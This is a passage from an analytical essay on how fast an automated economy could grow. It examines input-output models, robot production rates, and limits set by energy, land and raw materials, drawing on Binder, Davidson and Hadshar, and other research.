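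More cognitive labor could shorten some delays. Simulations can eliminate bad designs before anyone builds a prototype, and better planning can reduce the time crews spend waiting for parts. But a pump that has to run for 1,000 hours without failing needs about six weeks of testing, however clever its designers are. A firm can test many pumps at once, but only if it has built them and has somewhere to run them.

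Repairs show roughly how long the physical steps take on their own, because engineers already have the design. A raid in June 1943 closed the German synthetic rubber plant at Hüls for a month. The plant took three months to regain 72 percent of its capacity and seven to recover completely. At Leuna, several thousand men got part of the plant running about ten days after the first attack. Enough workers and a high priority can evidently speed up physical work too, but restoring a whole plant still took months.

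New construction can take longer. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship when Russia invaded Ukraine, and it began planning some immediately. The first opened on December 17, 2022, almost ten months later. By the end of March 2023, the new terminals had supplied gas equal to only about 3 percent of normal consumption, while existing terminals in neighboring countries handled much more.

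Cheap cognitive labor could therefore cut many shortages from years to months, especially when the fix is new software or a different part that someone already makes. It would help less when the fix is a new plant. Toolmakers need machine tools to equip a factory for a new product, so an economy short of machines would have to give up some output at first to need fewer machines later.

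## How fast could machines multiply if they did the physical work too?

An economy can build more machines, but today it needs people to build and run them, and it can't produce workers the way it produces machines. Full automation would remove that limit because machines would do every task needed for production, including making more machines. Robots and chips would supply the labor, so an economy could increase both labor and physical capital by reinvesting its output.

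Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain why full automation changes the bottleneck argument. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital is below 1, an economy with a fixed workforce needs better technology to keep growing. Once machines can fully replace workers, it can keep growing just by adding machines. In their review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating only research might not.

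### Growth from copying machines

In the simplest model of such an economy, output is proportional to the stock of machines:

$$Y = AK, \qquad g = sA - \delta$$

K is the value of all machines, including robots, and A is the output that a dollar's worth of machines yields in a year. The economy invests a share s of its output Y in new machines, and a fraction δ of the old ones wears out each year. The growth rate is g.

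Suppose a dollar's worth of machines yields 50 cents of output a year, and 8 percent of machines wear out each year. If people reinvest a fifth of output, the economy grows 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. With the same machines, if they reinvest all of it, the economy grows 42 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months.

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, according to Damon Binder's essay for AI Frontiers, and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that they have little reason to invest more because there would be no one to staff additional factories. Robots could staff them, which would give Americans more reason to invest.

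Delays slow this kind of growth. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a formula for the case where new machines start work only after a delay of τ years. Leaving out consumption and wear, it is

$$g = A\,e^{-g\tau}$$

Machines that would double in number every year without a delay would take 1.6 years to double with a one-year delay and two years with a two-year delay. The faster machines would otherwise multiply, the more a delay slows them. If they were four times as productive, they would double every three months without a delay, but only about every eight months with a one-year delay.

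### The mix that grows fastest

Real machines are specialized, so a bakery's ovens can't make turbines. To find out how fast a whole economy could copy itself, economists need to know what each industry requires from the others. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to show these requirements. Each column lists the inputs to one industry's product, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

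The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such recipes allow. If all output goes back into production, it has to satisfy

$$x = Mx + Rx + g\,Ex$$

where x lists the output of every industry. Mx is the materials they use up, Rx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and gEx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The solution gives both the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

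An economy with two goods shows how this works. A machine can either make 10 tons of steel a year or build one new machine a year from 5 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out annually. The best use of 100 machines is to have a third make steel and two thirds build machines. The steelmakers then produce 333 tons, exactly what the builders need for 67 new machines. Ten of these replace machines that wear out, so the stock grows at a rate of 57 percent a year and doubles every 1.2 years. Any other division leaves either steel unused or builders idle.

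An economy that starts with the wrong mix takes longer to double its machines. Suppose 90 of the 100 machines can only make steel, and all new machines become builders. The number of machines then takes 2.9 years to double. By then about two thirds of the machines are builders, so the next doubling takes only 1.2 years.

### A doubling about once a year

Binder applied von Neumann's method to the American tables for 2017, which track 402 industries. He kept that year's production methods but replaced human labor with robots and data centers. Physical output would then double roughly every year. It would still double in well under two years with construction delays, and every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

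The technical series, which uses 398 industries, shows what goes into these figures. The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
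| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays before new capital starts work | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption of roughly half of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. That seems reasonable for mature factories, but early robot factories would probably stop more often.

In an input-output table, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between any two inputs is zero. The economy can still double every year because all the inputs grow together, so a low σ is not an objection to Binder's result.

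In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 5 percent of output to 20 percent and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent. In Binder's technical tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now, although his essay says such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

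Such an increase is possible because the computing power needed to match a person is very uncertain. Binder assumes one quadrillion operations per second, but estimates span four orders of magnitude. Each robot in his model costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost nonstop.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips might hold up the process, since chipmaking is complicated and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied this in detail. The objection has some merit, because an input-output table assumes that twice the spending buys twice the equipment. That assumption may fail for years at a time if a single company, such as ASML, makes an essential machine.

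The calculated doubling time could also be too long, because it assumes production methods designed around expensive human workers. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and a fast-growing economy would do better with cheap machines that wear out sooner. Binder estimates that such changes, without new technology, would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

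Returning to older production methods might also allow faster growth. The maximum growth rate implied by American tables has more than halved since 1947, mainly because firms replaced workers with machines. A steel mill with 50 workers and little equipment was too expensive to run in 2017, but it could be economical once robots supply cheap labor. These estimates are much less certain than the one-year figure, because the data can't confirm that industries could change their methods so much.

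Binder's figures apply only if machines can do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Why the first doubling would be slow

Today's economy has the wrong mix of output for rapid growth. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, and almost no robots that can work on their own. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modeled the transition to a faster-growing mix with a simpler table of 71 industries, holding consumption at its current level.

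Machinery and metal production would double within months, because they start so small. Electricity would take the longest of the important industries, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. If plants ran as they do now, electricity production would double in 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time 1.5 years after that. With plants running around the clock, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but a half-year construction delay would raise that to about four years.

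Reinvesting a larger share of output would speed up the first doubling only until the share reached about 70 percent. Beyond that, the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since most of that capital is either in use or, like housing, of little value to a factory.

Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the short run. Investors would compete for machinery and construction crews, idle factories would start up again, and more people might take factory jobs. Abundant cognitive labor could therefore make manual work more valuable for several years before robots replaced it.

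In a simpler model, the size of the initial investment matters little. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP into an automated sector that then grows on its own, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. A few enthusiastic investors could therefore start the process if the robots worked.

### Can people directed by AI fill the gap?

Davidson and Hadshar expect a tenfold gain from workers directed by AI before robots take over. In *The Industrial Explosion*, AI systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise them and coordinate large projects. The essay estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Former office workers would also double the supply of manual labor. These factors multiply to 12, which the essay rounds down to 10.

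Multiplying the gains together assumes that they are independent and that there are enough machines. Better firms often have better workers and equipment, so including a separate gain from raising every firm to the level of the best partly counts the same gain twice. Binder's estimate of the gain from better management is far lower. A manufacturing plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average one, and he expects AI to close only about a third of that gap.

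Machines limit output even more. In the earlier example with costs split equally among cognitive labor, manual labor and machines, unlimited cognitive labor and twice as many manual workers raised output only 48 percent. Making each of those workers twice as productive would raise the gain only to 57 percent, because they would still share the same machines. If better organization also tripled the output from all inputs, output would reach 4.7 times its original level. If organization instead added about 17 percent, Binder's figure, output would reach 1.8 times its original level.

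### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories could multiply by comparing what American manufacturers produce with the capital they use. Manufacturers' value added (output minus purchased materials and services) was $2.6 trillion in 2022, and their physical capital was $5.4 trillion. The essay gives both amounts in billions, which must be a misprint, since American private businesses hold about $27 trillion of equipment and structures.

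Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years, which is how long manufacturers would take to produce as much as they own if they used none of the new capital in the meantime. The essay's summary table inverts this formula, but its text correctly gives about two years. If manufacturers used the new capital immediately, the growth rate would be 48 percent a year and the doubling time 1.4 years.

Other costs lengthen the doubling time. If 8 percent of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years. If robots also cost as much as the workers they replaced, taking half of value added, it would take 4.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than that. They also think round-the-clock operation and much better managers would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

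Their estimate leaves out the mines, power plants and railroads that supply the factories, which would also have to expand. Binder's tables include them, which makes his figure more reliable. The two methods still give similar results, though partly because they share the assumption that machines can do everything.

The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar assumptions and gets six months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their figure to between one and two years because robot makers would need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the cognitive part of making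 robots.

A payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow. It assumes that robots keep earning human wages, but those wages would fall as robots became common. It also covers only the robots, which are 1.4 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. *The Industrial Explosion* gives an initial doubling time of about a year in some places and a few years in others.

Doublings could then get faster as producers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and so on. The whole series would fit into six years, but some physical limit would end it before then.

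The essay's last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger objects. The main support for this stage is an analogy with living things such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. The stage is speculative because flies can't build things like power plants.

### How many robots could factories make?

Robots now multiply much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew 9 percent in 2025. At that rate, the number would double in eight years.

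In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Companies made about 570,000 robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, and production of these arms takes eight years to double.

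Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how a sudden surge in demand could affect production growth. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold during it. Across the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. But even with wartime funding, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry.

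The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and existing suppliers could equip only about 500,000 robots a year, even if they sold to no one else. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Denain and Rivière think producers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely without unusual luck. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years, which roughly fits the upper part of this range. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, so production could eventually exceed their estimates if robots helped to build robots.

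Assembling 10 million robots a year would take about 20 very large plants and only 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. A shortage of labor for making robots is therefore not much of an obstacle, and it matters more whether the robots could do enough useful work.

### What robots could do in 2026

*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a robot that clothing manufacturers are testing. The robot separates pieces of soft, slippery fabric and lays them out for sewing. Its maker, Aitu, says it succeeds 97 percent of the time with one type of fabric and would pay for itself in about 18 months. That is far longer than five months, but short enough to attract buyers.

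But Aitu's chief executive told Tide News (2026), a Chinese outlet, that the robot works at 20 to 30 percent of a person's speed and needs different hands for different operations. At a quarter of human speed, a robot that never stopped would do about as much in a year as one full-time worker, whereas each of Binder's robots replaces four.

Robots do better at some repetitive jobs. According to Xinhua, one made by PIABOT Robotics cuts threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. The company says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in another trial. But both companies' robots handle one station at a time. Driving screws is still difficult because a robot has to align the threads and adjust for nuts that are slightly the wrong size. Executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take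 your job* (2026) say the machines struggle whenever a task departs from a programmed routine.

These results show that full automation has not begun, and that the machines would have to improve a great deal before Binder's calculation applied. They don't refute the one-year doubling time, because it assumes much better AI.

### Could an AI that does remote work also run robots?

Binder argues that the improvement robots still need is mostly cognitive. Some remote workers are mechanical engineers or animators, so an AI system that could do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Such a system could also operate a robot.

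His best evidence comes from remote control. Since the late 1940s, people have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material from a safe distance. Operators later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple hardware can evidently do skilled work when a competent mind controls it.

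This evidence also weakens the opposite view, found in Bara's model, that people will keep essential physical jobs forever. The model assumes that no amount of computing power could do some of these jobs. A job that a person can already do by controlling a machine is unlikely to be one of them, because only the control remains to be automated.

However, this depends on what counts as remote work. If it includes steering a robot from another room, an AI that can do all remote work can steer robots by definition. If it means only office work, an AI could do all of it and still be unable to steer a robot. An engineer can design an excellent pump without being able to tighten a bolt by feel, and AI systems may likewise be superb designers before they are competent mechanics.

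Remote control also shows only that a robot can do a task, not that it can do it cheaply. Binder notes that companies have used it only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was usually slower or more expensive than doing the work directly. If a skilled person operating Aitu's robot could sew at full speed, better AI would solve the problem, but if that person were also slow, the robot would need better hands. Testing a few hundred factory tasks this way would show how much of the gap is cognitive.

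Binder's claim is probably right for many tasks in the long run, since AI can direct both humanoids and purpose-built machines. The claim is weaker on timing, because AI can learn to write code from existing text, but companies have to use actual robots to collect much of the data for physical work.

### How strong are the counterarguments?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine reasons why AI might not raise world growth to 30 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in 2.6 years. They judge each reason unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Even so, they give such growth only about an even chance of happening this century if AI can do most or all human work.

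Those judgments are compatible, because obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together have a substantial chance of preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu call five of the nine "unlikely" to do so: regulation, inputs that investment can't increase, slow automation, AI systems that don't reliably do what people want, and errors in measuring GDP. If each had a 13 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one would prevent it. But the obstacles are probably related. For example, if AI were extremely good at solving problems, it might overcome several at once.

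Slow automation seems the most serious of the five, given what robots can do now. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that general-purpose robotics might take so long to develop that growth never becomes explosive. They answer that the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, so growth would be fast even if it came late. They also think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could take. That figure comes mainly from estimates of how much computing power AI training needs, which are a weak guide to how long companies would take to perfect a robot hand.

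On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s. Binder likewise expects some country to allow automated factories even if others refuse. Both arguments suggest that regulation would delay growth more than prevent it. But a delay of several decades would give governments time to prepare.

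The cost of robots matters more in their model than in Binder's. They calculate that growth reaches 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where s is the share of output that people save. At $15,000 for the computing power that replaces one worker, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. That leaves out the robot's body. If every worker also needed a quarter of a $100,000 robot, the required rate would be about 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. If robots were as slow as Aitu's, each worker would need a whole one, and the rate would be 83 percent.

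For comparison, China's economy has grown about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20 to 30 percent a year after full automation, based on the past growth of computing power. Output would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years. That growth is slower than Binder's forecast but about ten times as fast as the world economy has usually grown.

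### What a head start is worth

Industrial capacity has long been a basis of military power, and an automated economy could make weapons without taking workers from other work. Binder writes that a small population would no longer limit a country's arsenal. He adds that governments would depend less on their citizens, whom they would not need as taxpayers or soldiers. Rulers with oil wealth can already ignore their people more easily than other rulers can.

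Binder calculates that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In general, if two countries start with equal economies and follow the same path, the leader's advantage is

$$2^{\,\text{lead}/\text{doubling time}}$$

A two-year lead gives the leader 2.3 times its rival's production if output doubles every 20 months, but only 1.4 times if output doubles every four years. The advantage would therefore be small during the slow start. In Binder's transition model, with plants running as they do now, the leader's electricity production quadruples after about six years. By then, a rival two years behind has roughly doubled its own, so the leader produces about twice as much.

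The countries may also start from very different positions. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States installed almost 38,500, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report by Li Hanlin (2026). If both countries' installations doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about 3.2 years to make up the ninefold difference. Robot installations are only a rough measure of industrial strength, but they suggest a country could be first to develop the necessary AI and still have fewer machines.

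A country could also catch up by consuming less. In Binder's example, two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 80 percent a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Authoritarian governments may find it easier to hold down consumption, which could give them the advantage that Forethought's podcast considers. But a democracy that felt threatened could hold down consumption too, as the United States did in the Second World War.

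## Would energy, land and raw materials become the limit?

An automated economy could end shortages of robots, power plants, mines and chip factories by building more of them, but it could not make more land, sunlight or ore. Because the Earth's land area is fixed, growth that needs land eventually depends on getting more from each acre. The amount of minerals such as copper in the ground is also fixed, but miners can look for new deposits and work poorer ones at a higher cost.

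### A small share can hide a hard limit

Fossil fuel has taken roughly 5 percent of American income since the Second World War, so it is tempting to conclude that a shortage could never do much harm. But a factor share only describes the effect of small changes. To see the effect of a large one, we can turn the ceiling formula for unlimited cognitive labor around, fixing one input and letting everything else grow without limit. If the fixed input starts with a share e of all costs, output can rise at most to

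$$\left(\frac{1}{e}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its starting level. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the fixed input and everything else, and it must be below 1. As output approaches the ceiling, the fixed input's share of costs rises toward 100 percent.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, estimated this σ for fossil fuel from yearly American data since 1949. Their estimate of 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, is indistinguishable from zero. When fuel prices jumped in the 1970s, firms kept using almost as much fuel, so fuel's share of income rose along with the price. With a σ of 0.8, the same data would imply that fuel-saving technology improved by 350 percent in one year of the 1990s. Only values below about 0.05 imply a believable history of that technology.

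This method assumes that technology changes smoothly, and it treats slow adjustment by firms as technical progress. The estimate therefore describes what firms can do within about a year. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) compares countries and finds a σ between 0.27 and 0.44 for energy and other inputs. Germany's loss of Russian gas implied a σ of about 0.14. The later *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) sets σ at 0.02.

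| σ between the fixed input and everything else | Where the value comes from | Ceiling if the fixed input starts at 5% of costs | Ceiling if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Hassler and colleagues | 1.06 times today's output | 1.10 times |
| 0.14 | German gas crisis | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.27 | *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*, lowest | 3.0 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.44 | *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*, highest | 10.5 times | 37 times |

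In the top row, an economy with unlimited robots but no additional energy could grow only 6 percent. A fixed supply of even an input that starts at 1 percent of costs would stop growth almost at once. To grow further, the economy would have to produce more energy or find ways to need less of it.

### How research turned toward saving energy

The energy efficiency of American firms improved much faster after the oil shocks. Hassler and colleagues estimate that the output firms got from a unit of fossil fuel, other things equal, rose 0.15 percent a year between 1949 and 1973 and 2.44 percent a year after that. Progress was fastest while prices were high, at 3.69 percent a year up to 1981, and slowed to 1.80 percent when fuel became cheaper again.

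The efficiency of capital and labor moved the other way. In the underlying trends, each extra percentage point of growth in that efficiency was associated with 1.23 points less growth in energy efficiency. Hassler and colleagues infer that research capacity is limited and goes toward saving whatever is scarce. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one country and essentially one episode. If energy-intensive factories had moved abroad after 1973, measured American energy efficiency would have improved in much the same way without any research.

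In their model, research makes energy and other inputs much better substitutes in the long run than they are within a year. Energy's share of income then settles at a level that depends on the trade-off between the two kinds of research, and the amount of fuel left in the ground doesn't affect it. When growth rates are small, the share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+T}$$

where T is the number of points of energy-saving growth that the economy gains by giving up one point of growth in the efficiency of capital and labor. A T of 1.23 gives a share of 45 percent. The parameters in the 2021 paper imply a T of about 13 and a share of about 7 percent. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, likewise put the long-run share of fossil energy a little below 10 percent, but at 100 percent if no one directs research at saving energy.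 Estimates that range from 7 to 45 percent show how little anyone knows about T, although the later work replaces the earlier.

The model has a fixed number of researchers. If AI multiplied both kinds of research equally, both kinds of efficiency would improve faster. T would stay roughly the same, so energy's share would hardly change. Cheap cognitive labor would therefore help a great deal with an energy shortage, provided it could do this kind of research.

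The required pace of energy saving is a problem, however. When σ between energy and other inputs is close to zero, output grows at about the growth rate of the energy supply plus the rate at which energy efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by 2.44 percent a year, the energy needed per unit of output halves in 29 years. In an economy that doubled its output every year without using more energy, it would have to halve every year. Physics also limits some savings, since heating and melting a ton of scrap steel takes at least 350 kilowatt-hours, no matter how many researchers work on the furnace. An industrial explosion would therefore have to increase the energy supply as well.

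### How far buildings and yields can replace land

How well other inputs can replace land depends on what the land is for. A factory or data center needs floor space, and builders can stack floors. The Empire State Building has a floor area about thirty times that of its site. Building higher gets expensive because each additional floor requires a stronger frame and more elevator space. Still, a shortage of building sites would probably raise costs long before it stopped construction.

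Farmers can also get more from an acre. American corn yields are roughly seven times as high as in the 1930s, which works out to growth of about 2 percent a year. A population that wanted twice as much food every few years would need yields to grow much faster, or far more farmland. We can't estimate σ between land and other inputs from this increase, because farmers got better seeds at the same time as more fertilizer and machinery, and the effects are hard to separate.

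Solar power has a firmer limit. Ordinary panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, so even perfect panels would produce only about five times as much from the same site. Hassler and colleagues extend their model so that green energy depends on spending and on a fixed input such as land, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. They give the inputs equal weight, so doubling the energy from the same land takes four times the spending, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times. They chose these values for illustration, and an elasticity of 1 can't hold once panels approach perfect efficiency.

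Land use already affects how companies power AI. According to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), developers who generate their own electricity rarely choose renewables, because gas plants take up less land and can run on demand.

### Poorer ore and the end of cheap oil

In the AI Frontiers essay, Binder argues that natural resources alone would not prevent an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so he expects that even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.

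The small share is a good guide to the input Binder describes, because people can go on producing it at a higher cost. If every ton of ore took ten times as much equipment and energy to extract, the economy would need only about 9 percent more resources to produce the same output. Judging by the small share would be a mistake if some essential mineral ran out altogether, or if miners could not expand as fast as the factories they supply.

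Past prices support Binder on cost. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) finds that extraction of almost every major non-renewable resource rose greatly between 1700 and 2018, while prices showed stable trends. The paper's explanation is that rising demand gives companies an incentive to develop technology for deposits that were once uneconomic. Hassler and colleagues also find no upward trend in lead, zinc and copper prices since the war.

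But over those three centuries, miners usually had decades to respond to each doubling in demand. Ten doublings take about 230 years at 3 percent growth but only ten years if output doubles annually. Cheap cognitive labor could speed up the search for ore and the design of new processes, though someone would still have to drill, dig and build smelters.

Binder expects oil to be the only resource that runs short. Cheap reserves would be gone within two or three doublings of the economy. Coal and natural gas would last far longer, but burning them would change the climate. Without fossil fuels, the economy would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder calculates that, at today's costs, output would then double about every two years instead of every year.

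That penalty compounds, so after ten years output would be about 32 times its original level instead of about 1,000 times. The penalty could shrink, because Binder holds technology fixed and solar panels and batteries would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them. Either way, the switch away from oil would come early, while the economy was still short of the machines it needed to build the replacements.

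### What AI is short of now

Data centers already compete for power, and their electricity demand is projected to double in about five years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. The IEA now expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Total electricity demand is growing much more slowly, by 3.6 percent in 2026 according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), and at that rate would double in about twenty years.

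The agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* lists grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as obstacles to faster growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected total capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. In several major markets, announced data centers would need more power than the whole local system now delivers at its peak. Companies will probably cancel or delay some of them.

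All of these are shortages of things people can produce. A data center takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A company can therefore own chips and a finished building and still have to wait for electricity.

Chips also limit the supply of cognitive labor. Based on the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027, Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. That is equivalent to 4 to 20 percent of the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion. The agents might get more or less done per hour than a person.

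Epoch AI adds that the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. Software can thus make up for a shortage of chips, with some loss of capability. But the chips also need electricity, and the estimate is based on the supply of memory rather than power.

### Waiting for permits and power lines

BloombergNEF finds that many data center developers plan to pay for their own gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection, because a data center that opens sooner earns much more. If companies built and ran all the gas plants announced for American data centers, they would add emissions equal to 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 total. Plants meant to be temporary may also keep running after the data centers connect to the grid.

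Governments are trying to shorten the queue for grid connections. Some let a project keep its place only if the developer shows that it is well advanced or commits money to it. Others connect a data center sooner if it brings its own generation or accepts a supply that the grid operator can interrupt. Special economic zones near spare grid capacity can speed up permits. How well these measures work is uncertain. Texas, for example, has begun to study connection requests in batches, but BloombergNEF has seen no evidence yet that this helps.

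Cheap cognitive labor could prepare applications, plan power line routes and check designs for safety within hours. It could also help opponents write objections, and it could flood agencies with applications for projects that no one will build. If officials had to review every file themselves, they would become the bottleneck. But governments can change that requirement. Germany opened its first liquefied natural gas terminal within ten months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that urgency can remove much of the usual delay.

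Construction would still take time. *The Industrial Explosion* says a new factory now takes one or two years to build. To double the number of robots every five months, companies would have to finish factories in weeks, about fifty times as fast. The paper says this would probably be very expensive and might be impossible without new technology.

If all new capital had to wait five years for a power line, the number of machines would double only about every three years instead of every year, according to Binder's formula for delays. Companies would avoid some of that delay by generating power on site, as data center developers already plan to do.

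### Twelve or thirteen doublings

Some limits would remain even if every permit came through at once. At the Earth's distance from the sun, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. The planet intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of it and reflects roughly 30 percent, which leaves about 121,000 terawatts. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. The number of doublings between the two is

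$$\log_2\frac{121{,}000}{20} \approx 12.6$$

Practical ceilings are lower. If solar panels covered all the land on Earth and turned a fifth of the sunlight reaching them into electricity, they would produce about 5,500 terawatts, or eight doublings above current energy use. Nuclear plants need much less land, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear plants supplied the energy, six doublings of current use would release heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet roughly two thirds as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

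| Ceiling on energy use | Doublings from today | Years if energy use doubles every year | Years if it doubles every four years | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 5.9 | 6 | 24 | 210 |
| Solar panels on all land | 8.1 | 8 | 32 | 280 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 12.6 | 13 | 50 | 440 |

The speed of growth affects these dates much more than the exact height of the ceilings. If a ceiling were twice as high, the economy would reach it only one doubling later. The ceilings also leave room for a great deal of wealth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. If energy use rose in proportion, it would still be below all three ceilings.

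The physical limit on energy use is therefore too distant to be a reason to expect slow growth now, but shortages can still occur well below it. Data centers may use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, which is about a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even so, companies will be waiting for power lines and transformers.

The ceilings do rule out some of the fastest forecasts. Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of their main calculation, but suggest that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them. Suppose the number starts at 5 million and doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, one of the rates they consider. It would take about 27 doublings for the doubling time to fall below a day, and there would then be about 670 trillion robots. At 500 watts each,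 they would need nearly three times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun. If the doubling time instead halved after every doubling, the fastest rate they consider likely, there would be only about 2.6 billion robots when the doubling time fell below a day, and energy would not yet be a limit.
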